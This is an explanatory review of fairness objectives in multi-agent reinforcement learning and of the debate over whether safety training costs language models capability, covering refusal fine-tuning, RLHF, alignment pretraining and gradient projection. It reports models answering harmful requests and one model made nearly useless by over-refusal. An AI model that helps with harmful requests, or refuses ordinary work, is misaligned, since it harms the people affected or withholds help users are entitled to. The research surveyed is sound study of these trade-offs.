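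The second step fails if one pursuer is faster than another, because swapping them changes what happens next. The faster pursuer could then make most of the captures even though all three follow the same policy. In a team with mixed abilities, this constraint would still restrict how the agents cooperate, but it would no longer guarantee an even result.

In the experiments, identical policies spread captures evenly, but the success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9. The success rate of unconstrained teams fell much more slowly. Grupen and colleagues explain that herding requires pursuers to act differently in the same state, which their constraint prevents. Sunehag and colleagues had found that a shared network helped agents in maze tasks because it stopped one of them from becoming idle. The same restriction can prevent idleness or specialisation, so whether it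 helps depends on whether the task needs specialists.

Equivariance still allows some kinds of role. A rule such as "the pursuer nearest the evader makes the catch" treats all pursuers alike. The designers could also give each pursuer a random role number at the start of an episode and train one network to play all three roles. If two pursuers swapped places and numbers, they would swap actions too, so the proof would still apply and captures would even out over many episodes. This is the alternating arrangement from the earlier levelling-down example. Grupen and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and every pursuer would have to learn every role, but it suggests that their constraint was stricter than it needed to be to share captures evenly.

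They did test a softer version, in which each pursuer has its own network and training subtracts

λ · (1 − cos(difference between two pursuers' headings)),

averaged over the other pursuers. The bracket is 0 when both would head in the same direction from the same state, 1 when their directions are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite. This penalty cost little or nothing in captures down to a speed of 0.8. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, success held up until about 0.7, although captures became somewhat less even. With λ at 0.9 or above, the pursuers did as badly as those with identical policies, or worse.

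Like the Gini coefficient, the fairness score does not measure how well the agents perform. Pursuers that ran straight at the evader had very even scores but caught it much less often at low speeds.

### Unequal pay in Coins and Harvest

*Fairness over Equality* tests agents that earn different rewards. In one version of Coins, a high-reward agent earns 1.5 for each coin and a low-reward agent earns 0.5. The high-reward agent loses 3 when its partner takes one of its coins, and the low-reward agent loses 1. In Harvest, five agents earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5. The agents can also fire a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps without taking any of the target's points.

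The researchers compared selfish training, ordinary inequity aversion and a target of equal shares, running each method ten times. The equal-shares target is the 45° angle that McKee and colleagues used in the experiments from the previous section. This method is called social value orientation, a psychology term for how a person prefers to divide resources with others. The angle depends only on the ratio of the others' rewards to the agent's own, so doubling everyone's rewards does not change the penalty for missing the target, though it would double the inequity-aversion penalty.

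We can calculate what each agent can earn from the rules of Coins. The table shows returns for every four coins, assuming that the two colours are equally common.

| Behaviour | High-reward agent | Low-reward agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take coins of either colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each takes only its own coins | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Best outcome with equal returns | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Selfish agents took coins of both colours and ended with returns near zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-reward agent. This agent is ahead even when it collects only its own coins, so the guilt term penalises it for behaving well. Inequity aversion also rewards the low-reward agent for behaving badly, because taking one of its partner's coins closes the gap by 3.5 points. The equal-shares target improved little on selfish training. It had also done worse than inequity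 aversion in the ordinary version of Coins, so unequal rewards may not be the only reason for its poor result here.

In Harvest, inequity aversion made the low-reward agents stop moving, and the high-reward agents collected all the remaining apples. The high-reward agents scored well on sustainability, which measures how late in the episode agents earn their rewards, but half the group had stopped participating. Jaques and colleagues discarded similar runs because one agent never learned to pick apples.

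The size of the penalty helps explain why the low-reward agents gave up. An agent's smoothed reward settles at about nine times what it earns per step under the paper's settings. If everyone picked apples at the same rate, a low-reward agent would be behind five of the nine others, and its envy penalty would be about 30 times its earnings. Standing still is a poor response even to this penalty, because an extra apple narrows the gap for many steps. That makes the apple worth about 8 points in the agent's training objective, compared with 0.5 for a selfish agent. The low-reward agents therefore probably failed to learn that picking apples was better for them, because the penalty depended mostly on what the high-reward agents did.

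Under the equal-shares target, the low-reward agents kept playing but attacked the high-reward ones. If all agents pick apples at the same rate, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65°, and it can move closer to 45° by keeping a high-reward agent out of the game. Both types fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time removed from the game. The researchers infer from this that the low-reward agents were targeting them.

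### Repairing the comparison

The repaired methods make three changes:

- **Own range.** Each agent's smoothed reward is scaled between the lowest and highest values it has experienced so far, as in the prisoner's dilemma above.
- **Influence.** A separate multiplier for each type of agent strengthens its social preference, so that agents with more effect on the game can have a stronger reason to cooperate.
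- **Local information.** Agents see the scaled rewards only of agents in view. For the rest, they copy the most recent estimate held by a visible neighbour.

With repaired inequity aversion, both agents in Coins collected only their own coins. By the arithmetic above, the high-reward agent earned about three times as much as its partner, and both earned more than under selfish training. The repaired equal-shares method also produced higher returns than the original.

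In Harvest, both types now picked apples, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. The paper plots returns by type without stating the values, but if both types pick the same number of apples, the high-reward agents still earn three times as much.

The researchers also gave agents different abilities while rewarding them on the same terms. In Harvest, some agents had a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion raised returns above the selfish level but widened the gap between the two types, while the repaired methods brought their returns close together. In Coins, one agent could take a coin of its partner's colour to make only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. Under selfish training, the partner took most of these new coins, so the agent with the extra power received lower returns. Repaired inequity aversion led both agents to cooperate much faster than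 the ordinary version did.

The paper does not test the changes one at a time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The researchers also chose the multipliers by hand. For inequity aversion in Coins, they used 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one. The agent that controlled which coins appeared got 8, while its ordinary partner got 13.5, which does not fit the principle that influential agents should have stronger social preferences. Some of the improvement may come from this additional tuning.

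### Matching work to skill in healthcare teams

Equal workloads raise a similar problem when some agents are better at the work. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which three agents resuscitate a patient. They subtract a penalty from the team's reward, proportional to

m · L₁ + (1 − m) · L₂.

L₁ is the Gini coefficient of the number of subtasks each agent completes. L₂ measures poor matching between work and skill:

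L₂ = 1 − (total skill of the agents that did the subtasks) / (total skill if the best agent had done each one).

Suppose a team of three agents has six chest compressions to do, and one agent has a skill of 1 while the other two have 0.5. If the expert does all six, L₁ is 0.67 and L₂ is 0. If each agent does two, L₁ is 0 and L₂ is 0.33. The penalty is lower when the expert does all six if m is below 1/3, and lower for the even split if m is above 1/3. At m = 0.7, which Ekpo and colleagues recommend, the penalty is much lower for the even split.

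The table shows success rates, with standard deviations over four runs, for teams whose members had different specialities. FEN, the older method in which a controller switches between policies, ignores skill.

| Strength of penalty | m = 0 | m = 0.7 | FEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.44 |

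These results don't show that matching work to skill improves success, because the differences between the first two columns are smaller than the variation between runs. FEN has the highest average, but its standard deviation is 0.44, so some of its runs must have succeeded most of the time and others hardly ever.

A separate test, on a task that adds rescue breaths to chest compressions, looks more favourable. At a penalty strength of 1, the success rate was 0.06 with m = 0, 0.13 with m = 0.7 and 0.05 with m = 1. Ekpo and colleagues report the difference between 0.06 and 0.13 as a significant improvement over balancing workloads alone. By their formula, though, m = 0 counts only skill matching and m = 1 counts only workload, so the 0.06 is the result for skill matching alone. The mixture beat both extremes in this test, but in the table above, m = 0.7 did worse than m = 0 at the same penalty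 strength.

Teams with equal skills provide a cleaner comparison because their L₂ is always zero. Training with m = 0 then has no penalty, and training with m = 0.7 penalizes only unequal workloads. The success rate rose from 0.12 at m = 0 to 0.25 at m = 0.7, although the second figure has a standard deviation of 0.18. The most encouraging result for fairness in these teams therefore concerns sharing work among identical agents rather than matching work to skill.

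The choice of learning algorithm made a much larger difference. With no fairness penalty and twice as much training, the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues succeeded at the rescue-breaths task 74% of the time with specialised teams. It succeeded 80% of the time when all agents had the same skills and 61% when each agent was unable to do some subtasks, so differences in ability can make a task harder to learn even without a fairness rule.

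Having to share work can also help. In another experiment, chest compressions tired the agents, so they had to take turns. On that task, the success rate of specialised teams rose from 2% to 97% when they were trained with MAPPO, but stayed at about 78% with value decomposition. Ekpo and colleagues suggest that having to take turns makes coordination easier to learn.

### Which differences make fairness costly

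When agents receive unequal rewards and cannot transfer them, equalizing their returns greatly reduces the total. In the unequal version of Coins, equal returns would put the total 40% below the best possible, because the low-reward agent could catch up only by taking its partner's coins. If the high-reward agent could instead hand over 1 of its 3 points, both would have 2 and the total would stay at 4. Asking both agents to cooperate does not lower the total, whether or not they can transfer rewards.

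When roles are unequal, how much equitable training lowers performance depends on whether the agents can take turns. Identical pursuers could share the capturer's role over many episodes without lowering their success rate, provided that each learned every role. Performance falls when a rule requires identical behaviour but the task needs specialists. Pursuers faster than the evader do not need specialists, so fairness did not lower their performance.

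Differences in ability are harder to accommodate, because taking turns means that a weaker agent sometimes does the work. In the example with six chest compressions, an even split uses a third less skill than leaving them all to the expert. But we can learn little from these experiments about how much performance is lost in practice, because Grupen and colleagues' pursuers were all equally fast and Ekpo and colleagues' results vary too much between runs.

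### Whether redefined fairness is true by definition

Redefining fairness can make some of these losses seem to disappear. When one agent in Coins earns 3 and the other earns 1, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. But a comparison that scales each agent's return to its own cooperative range counts the same outcome as fair if both agents are at the top of their ranges. The claim that fairness and total return do not conflict then depends partly on the researchers' choice of scale.

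Every fairness rule has to compare agents. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) makes this point about games in which agents share a scarce resource. These games usually have many equilibria, and the conventional choice among them charges every agent the same price for using the resource. This choice, which many researchers call fair, assumes that one unit of cost means the same for every agent. The paper proposes stating which comparisons are justified and then choosing a fairness measure that relies only on those.

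Scaling by an agent's own range assumes instead that the distance from its worst outcome to its best matters equally for every agent. That is reasonable for judging how cooperatively an agent behaves, but less so for judging how well off it is. The repaired methods take the range from what the agent has experienced, so an agent whose smoothed reward has never exceeded 2 gets the top score at 2, and one whose smoothed reward has never exceeded 20 gets the same score at 20. If the other agents have always kept the first agent's reward low, the measure will not show it. Skill matching has a similar weakness. L₂ is zero when one expert does all the work, even though one of Ekpo and colleagues' aims was to prevent the overuse of experts.

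The claim that equitable training raises returns is not circular in this way, because returns exclude the fairness penalty and do not depend on the definition of fairness. Repaired inequity aversion raised both agents' returns in Coins, which the definition did not guarantee. Researchers can separate the two claims by choosing the scale and the multipliers before training and by reporting returns for each type of agent in the game's original units.

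## The dispute over whether safety training costs capability

Researchers have a similar disagreement about language models. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason step by step, or refuse harmful requests. Alignment training, or safety training, is the part of this further training that aims to make a model do what people want without causing harm. Some researchers find that it lowers a model's scores on general tests, and others find that it raises them. The loss is known as the alignment tax, so a gain is a negative tax.

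### What the tax includes

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, so delay was part of the idea early on. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax broadly, as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, computing power or lower performance.

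Jan Leike, who worked on early alignment training at OpenAI, separates these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a lower score on some task. A development tax is the money, computing power and labour that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which fell from about nine months for GPT-3 to three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division into performance, cost and date.

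Leike also proposes a way to convert lost performance into money, by measuring how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one question in ten, the three extra attempts add 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four.)

How much an alignment tax matters depends on the competition. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch. But if a company used AI for alignment research, and that work cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

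### The before-and-after formula

Most experiments measure only the performance tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a gain.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, use the same difference for reasoning tests but count every gain as zero, so the tax can never be negative. This rule also makes random variation look like a tax. If safety training has no real effect, and a model is equally likely to score 2 points higher or lower by chance, the average tax comes out as 1 point.

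*SAVeR2* also uses a stricter baseline. It trains on safety and reasoning examples together, and at each step it compares the combined update with one that uses only the reasoning examples. Suppose a model scores 60 before training, 63 after combined training, and 65 after the same amount of reasoning-only training. The tax is −3 relative to the starting model but 2 relative to the reasoning-only model. The first figure is useful for judging whether safety training damaged the model, and the second for deciding how a developer should use its computing power.

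Outsiders may not have access to a version of a released model that differs only in its safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) approximates one by altering the weights of four open models so that they largely stop refusing requests. It then tests whether safety training reduces capability more for users of some languages than others, a difference that an average score would hide. But removing refusals can't restore an ability that safety training has overwritten, so this comparison could miss part of the loss.

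### Losses after training on human feedback

An early measurement came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Leike reports that the first version did worse on some question-answering and translation tests after RLHF than before it. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most but not all of the loss.

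In another early remedy, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged a model's weights from before and after RLHF. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), a post from the company AE Studio, reports that averaging balanced alignment and the model's original abilities better than more complex methods did.

InstructGPT's losses may have had little to do with safety in the narrow sense. According to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to be harmless, which suggests that the losses came from training on human preferences in general.

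### Safety training for reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, directly studied training models to refuse. They started with s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering, and fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. Of the two datasets they used, DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning followed by a refusal.

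The table shows the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

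Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy fell by 31 points, to below its level before the model learned to reason. One likely reason is that every training example had the same short reasoning, so the model learned to think less about everything. Training on SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Almost half of that loss came from AIME24, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, on which the model answered nine correctly instead of twelve.

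The conclusion about SafeChain reverses if the baseline is the model before reasoning training. The final model is 16 points more accurate than that baseline but gives almost twice as many harmful answers, so the two training stages together increased capability and reduced safety.

Results for two other reasoning models show that safety training can reduce capability without making a model safer. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal made both models much safer but lowered each one's score by about 15 points.

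Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results support a weaker claim, because the loss of capability varied so much between datasets. They suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little with SafeChain because that dataset's responses, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled what the model being trained would have written anyway.

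In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can lose reasoning ability even when it learns from safe answers it wrote itself, if those answers are fixed in advance. When they compared a model's word choices with those of a copy told to be safe, the two differed most within the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words), where an opening such as "Sure" tends to commit the model to answering. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so it also changes the model in ways that have little to do with refusing.

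In one method, the model writes a new answer during training, and a copy of the model given a safety instruction provides a target for each token. Where the two already agree, training changes almost nothing. Across five models, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers, and the smallest models improved most. Some of the loss of capability therefore comes from how developers teach refusal and is not inherent in making a model safer.

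### Gains in larger models

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the effect of RLHF on capability depended on a model's size. They trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless, then compared them with the same models before RLHF on seven general tests. After RLHF, small models did worse on many of the tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples and equally well when it did. TriviaQA was the only test on which these larger models did worse. RLHF also made models that had already been trained on code better at programming.

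These results suggest that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. A model trained only to predict text may not treat a question as something to answer, and a few examples in the prompt make the task clear. If RLHF had added much new knowledge or reasoning, the larger RLHF models should have kept their advantage when both versions were given examples.

Bai and colleagues warn that experiments on small models alone could mislead researchers about larger ones. They suggest that larger models learn more efficiently from extra training and forget less of what they already know. But Huang and colleagues found a loss of capability in models with 32 billion parameters. The training data also differed. Bai and colleagues rewarded useful answers as well as harmless ones, while Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only on responses to harmful questions.

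This difference makes it hard to attribute the gains to safety training. Bai and colleagues say helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. When they trained a model to judge answers mainly on one of these qualities, it did much worse than chance at judging the other. Harmlessness training could therefore have lowered performance while helpfulness training raised it by more. To isolate the effect of harmlessness training, researchers would need to compare a model trained for both with one trained only to be helpful, on the same general tests.

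### The argument for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio's researchers used the results of Bai and colleagues to argue more broadly for seeking techniques that make a model more capable because they make it more aligned. Companies would adopt these techniques to stay competitive, whether or not they cared about safety. The researchers also mention a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

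Their main example is RLHF. It makes models less toxic and much more useful, and the leading companies all use it. They point out that GPT-4 is more useful and more aligned than the raw model it came from.

Comments on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raise the same baseline problem. The raw model is a weak comparison, because RLHF trains a model both to respond to requests and to decline dangerous ones. One commenter expects that a model trained on the judgments of people who cared only about helpfulness would have been at least as capable. Another argues that alignment still carried a tax if the company could have gained more capability by spending the same money differently. This argument applies the stricter baseline from *SAVeR2* to a company's whole budget.

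Another objection is that alignment research might make the average model more useful while a safe version of very powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The average tax would then be negative, but the tax that matters for avoiding a catastrophe would still be positive. AE Studio's researchers accept this distinction but reply that they favour only techniques that improve safety and capability together.

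Their 2025 follow-up lists ten examples of alignment research that improves performance. Several are methods for checking a model's reasoning or giving it feedback on each step of a mathematics problem. These methods make answers more accurate, but accuracy on mathematics problems is itself a capability, so the gain isn't surprising. The list also includes the weight-averaging method of Lin and colleagues, which reduces a tax instead of producing a gain. The follow-up concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax.

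### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also try to improve alignment before a model learns to act as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents, such as news articles and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

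They then gave each model short scenarios with an aligned option and a misaligned one. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The ordinary model was choosing almost at random between the two options, so the documents seem to have created a preference where there was hardly any.

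The difference remained after all the models went through the same further training, including safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

The capability tests came after this further training. The table shows the share of correct answers on four of the seven tests and the average for all seven. In the last two rows, the added documents appeared only in the final 9% or 1% of initial training.

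| Added documents | Exam questions (MMLU) | Easy science (ARC) | Maths (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Throughout | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Final 9% | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Final 1% | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Tice and colleagues call the loss of 2 to 4 points a minimal safety tax. That is fair on average, but some individual losses are larger. Adding the documents throughout training lowered the PIQA score from 0.66 to 0.55. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing gives 0.50, and the drop removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of training avoided most of that loss, while adding them in the final 9% avoided little of it. Both late versions scored 6 points lower on exam questions.

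We can't tell how much of this is chance, because Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind. This is a common weakness in such comparisons. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

The experiment therefore supports the view that safety training slightly reduces capability rather than improving it. It measured alignment by which option the model picked in a short scenario, and we can't tell from a model this small whether the effect would hold in long tasks where misbehaviour takes planning.

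### Removing the conflict from each update

A more direct way to reduce the tax is to change the training step. Each step moves the model's parameters against the gradient, which points towards higher error. If a step that makes the model safer also increases its error on general questions, the model loses capability.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues keep small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness in their main experiments. From each set they calculate a gradient, and together these gradients define the directions that matter for capability. They then remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions:

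g′ = g − Σⱼ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ.

Here g is the safety gradient, and the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the capability gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and only the first affects its answers to general questions. A safety gradient of (−2, 5) then becomes (0, 5), so the step improves safety without changing the first parameter.

This protection is approximate, and it holds only for small steps and only for the abilities that the general examples represent. The important directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

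Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. In safety training, the models first imitated safe answers, then learned to favour better answers over worse ones through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows averages of the published scores on four safety tests and six general ones.

| Training | Qwen: safety, general | Llama: safety, general |
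|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8, 56.9 | 62.7, 49.3 |
| Standard safety training | 88.4, 51.8 | 79.7, 43.1 |
| With weights averaged | 77.6, 54.5 | 72.7, 48.2 |
| With general examples mixed in | 73.7, 54.1 | 69.2, 48.0 |
| With projection | 87.8, 55.0 | 80.0, 47.9 |

Standard safety training lowered general ability by 5.1 points on Qwen and 6.3 on Llama. Projection reduced these losses to 1.9 and 1.4 points with almost no decrease in safety. The two older remedies reduced the losses by similar amounts but decreased safety much more. Most of the recovered ability was in following precise instructions. Qwen's score on this had dropped from 64 to 52, and projection restored it to 64. On exam questions, though, Qwen did slightly worse with projection than without it.

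The headline figures are less informative. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection increased the "average performance gain" from 34% to 43% on Qwen and from 20% to 33% on Llama. The published scores reproduce both Qwen figures if the gain is the average percentage change across all ten tests, including those for safety and those for general ability. Such an average gives a lot of weight to small changes in very low scores. Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 3.33 before safety training, 0.53 after standard training and 3.03 with projection. That 2.5-point difference between the two methods accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points by which projection improved Qwen's average. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and safety separately, which would avoid this problem.

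Projection also reduces the performance tax but adds a development tax, because training takes longer. In one comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and just over 4 hours with general examples mixed in.

After the first stage of safety training with projection, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than the original model on all four general tests reported. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that safety training always makes small models less capable.

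This form of projection gives up some possible gains, because it removes any overlap between the safety gradient and the capability directions, including overlap that would have improved general ability. *SAVeR2* removes the overlap only when the two gradients conflict. Its rule is

g′ = g − [min(0, g · r) / ‖r‖²] · r,

where r is the gradient for reasoning. If the two gradients agree, g · r is positive and the safety gradient stays as it was. *SAVeR2* reports better safety without a loss of general reasoning on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. However, the method also selects the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so skills that appear only in the other examples have less protection.

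### What fair agents and safer models have in common

The *SAVeR2* rule uses the same calculation as FCGrad does when an agent's own return conflicts with the group's. FCGrad protects either the agent's return or the group's, depending on which is higher, while *SAVeR2* always protects reasoning. In both methods, the added objective reduces performance only when it moves the parameters in a conflicting direction, and training can remove much of that conflict.

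The earlier proof that a fairness constraint cannot raise the best attainable total also applies to safety constraints. The most capable safe model cannot be more capable than the most capable model overall. But training rarely finds the most capable model, so safety training can still improve the model it starts with. Bai and colleagues' larger models improved on raw models that were hard to use, much as fair agents in Cleanup improved on agents that had never learned to harvest. Neither result shows that adding a safety or fairness objective beats the best training aimed at performance alone.

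Safety scores can also mislead in the same way as the Gini coefficient, which falls to zero when every agent earns nothing. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama by a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, its score for rejecting harmful requests rose to 99.9%, but its score for following instructions fell from 67 to 17. A model that can do very little is unlikely to do much harm, so a safety score is informative only alongside a capability score.

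### Who gets the benefit

Equitable training and safety training differ in how the added objective can improve an agent's performance. In a prisoner's dilemma, guilt on both sides can raise both agents' rewards because each benefits when the other cooperates. A model taking a science test has no partner whose cooperation could raise its score. Its refusal to help someone build a weapon protects other people, but their safety doesn't make the test easier. Evidence that fairness helps agents through their partners' behaviour is therefore no reason to expect safer models to score higher on tests. The claim that an added objective improves the learning signal might still apply to safety training, and researchers can test it on a single model.

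AE Studio's researchers also hope for a negative tax from "prosocial" AI, which would count other agents' interests among its own goals. One commenter objects that an agent with goal A will achieve less of A if it must also serve goal B. The researchers reply that B should become one of the agent's goals. That resolves the conflict by changing the measure of success, but the agent's return from the environment could still fall.

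Whether equitable training lowers an agent's own score depends on its partner. In the coin-splitting game of Piche and colleagues, when both models trained on the total reward, each scored about 22 points a round more than it would have in a selfish pair. When only one did, it scored 10 points less. General tests can't detect either effect, so testing AE Studio's claim about prosocial AI requires experiments with several kinds of partner.

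Competition between the companies that build the models is the closest match to the prisoner's dilemma. Leike argues that in a highly competitive market, companies can't bear a large alignment tax unless everyone has to meet the same standard. Suppose two companies have 50 customers each, and if only one bears the tax, it loses 10 customers to the other. Suppose each unsafe model also causes accidents that drive away 8 customers from each company. The companies then have the following numbers of customers:

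| | Company 2 trains for safety | Company 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 trains for safety | 50, 50 | 32, 52 |
| Company 1 does not | 52, 32 | 34, 34 |

Each company does better by skipping safety training, whatever the other does, but both do better if both train for safety than if neither does. A common standard would give each company 50 customers instead of 34, even if safety training lowered every model's test scores. If a technique didn't lower capability, a company that was the only one to train for safety would keep 42 customers, and safety training would be the better choice even without a standard.
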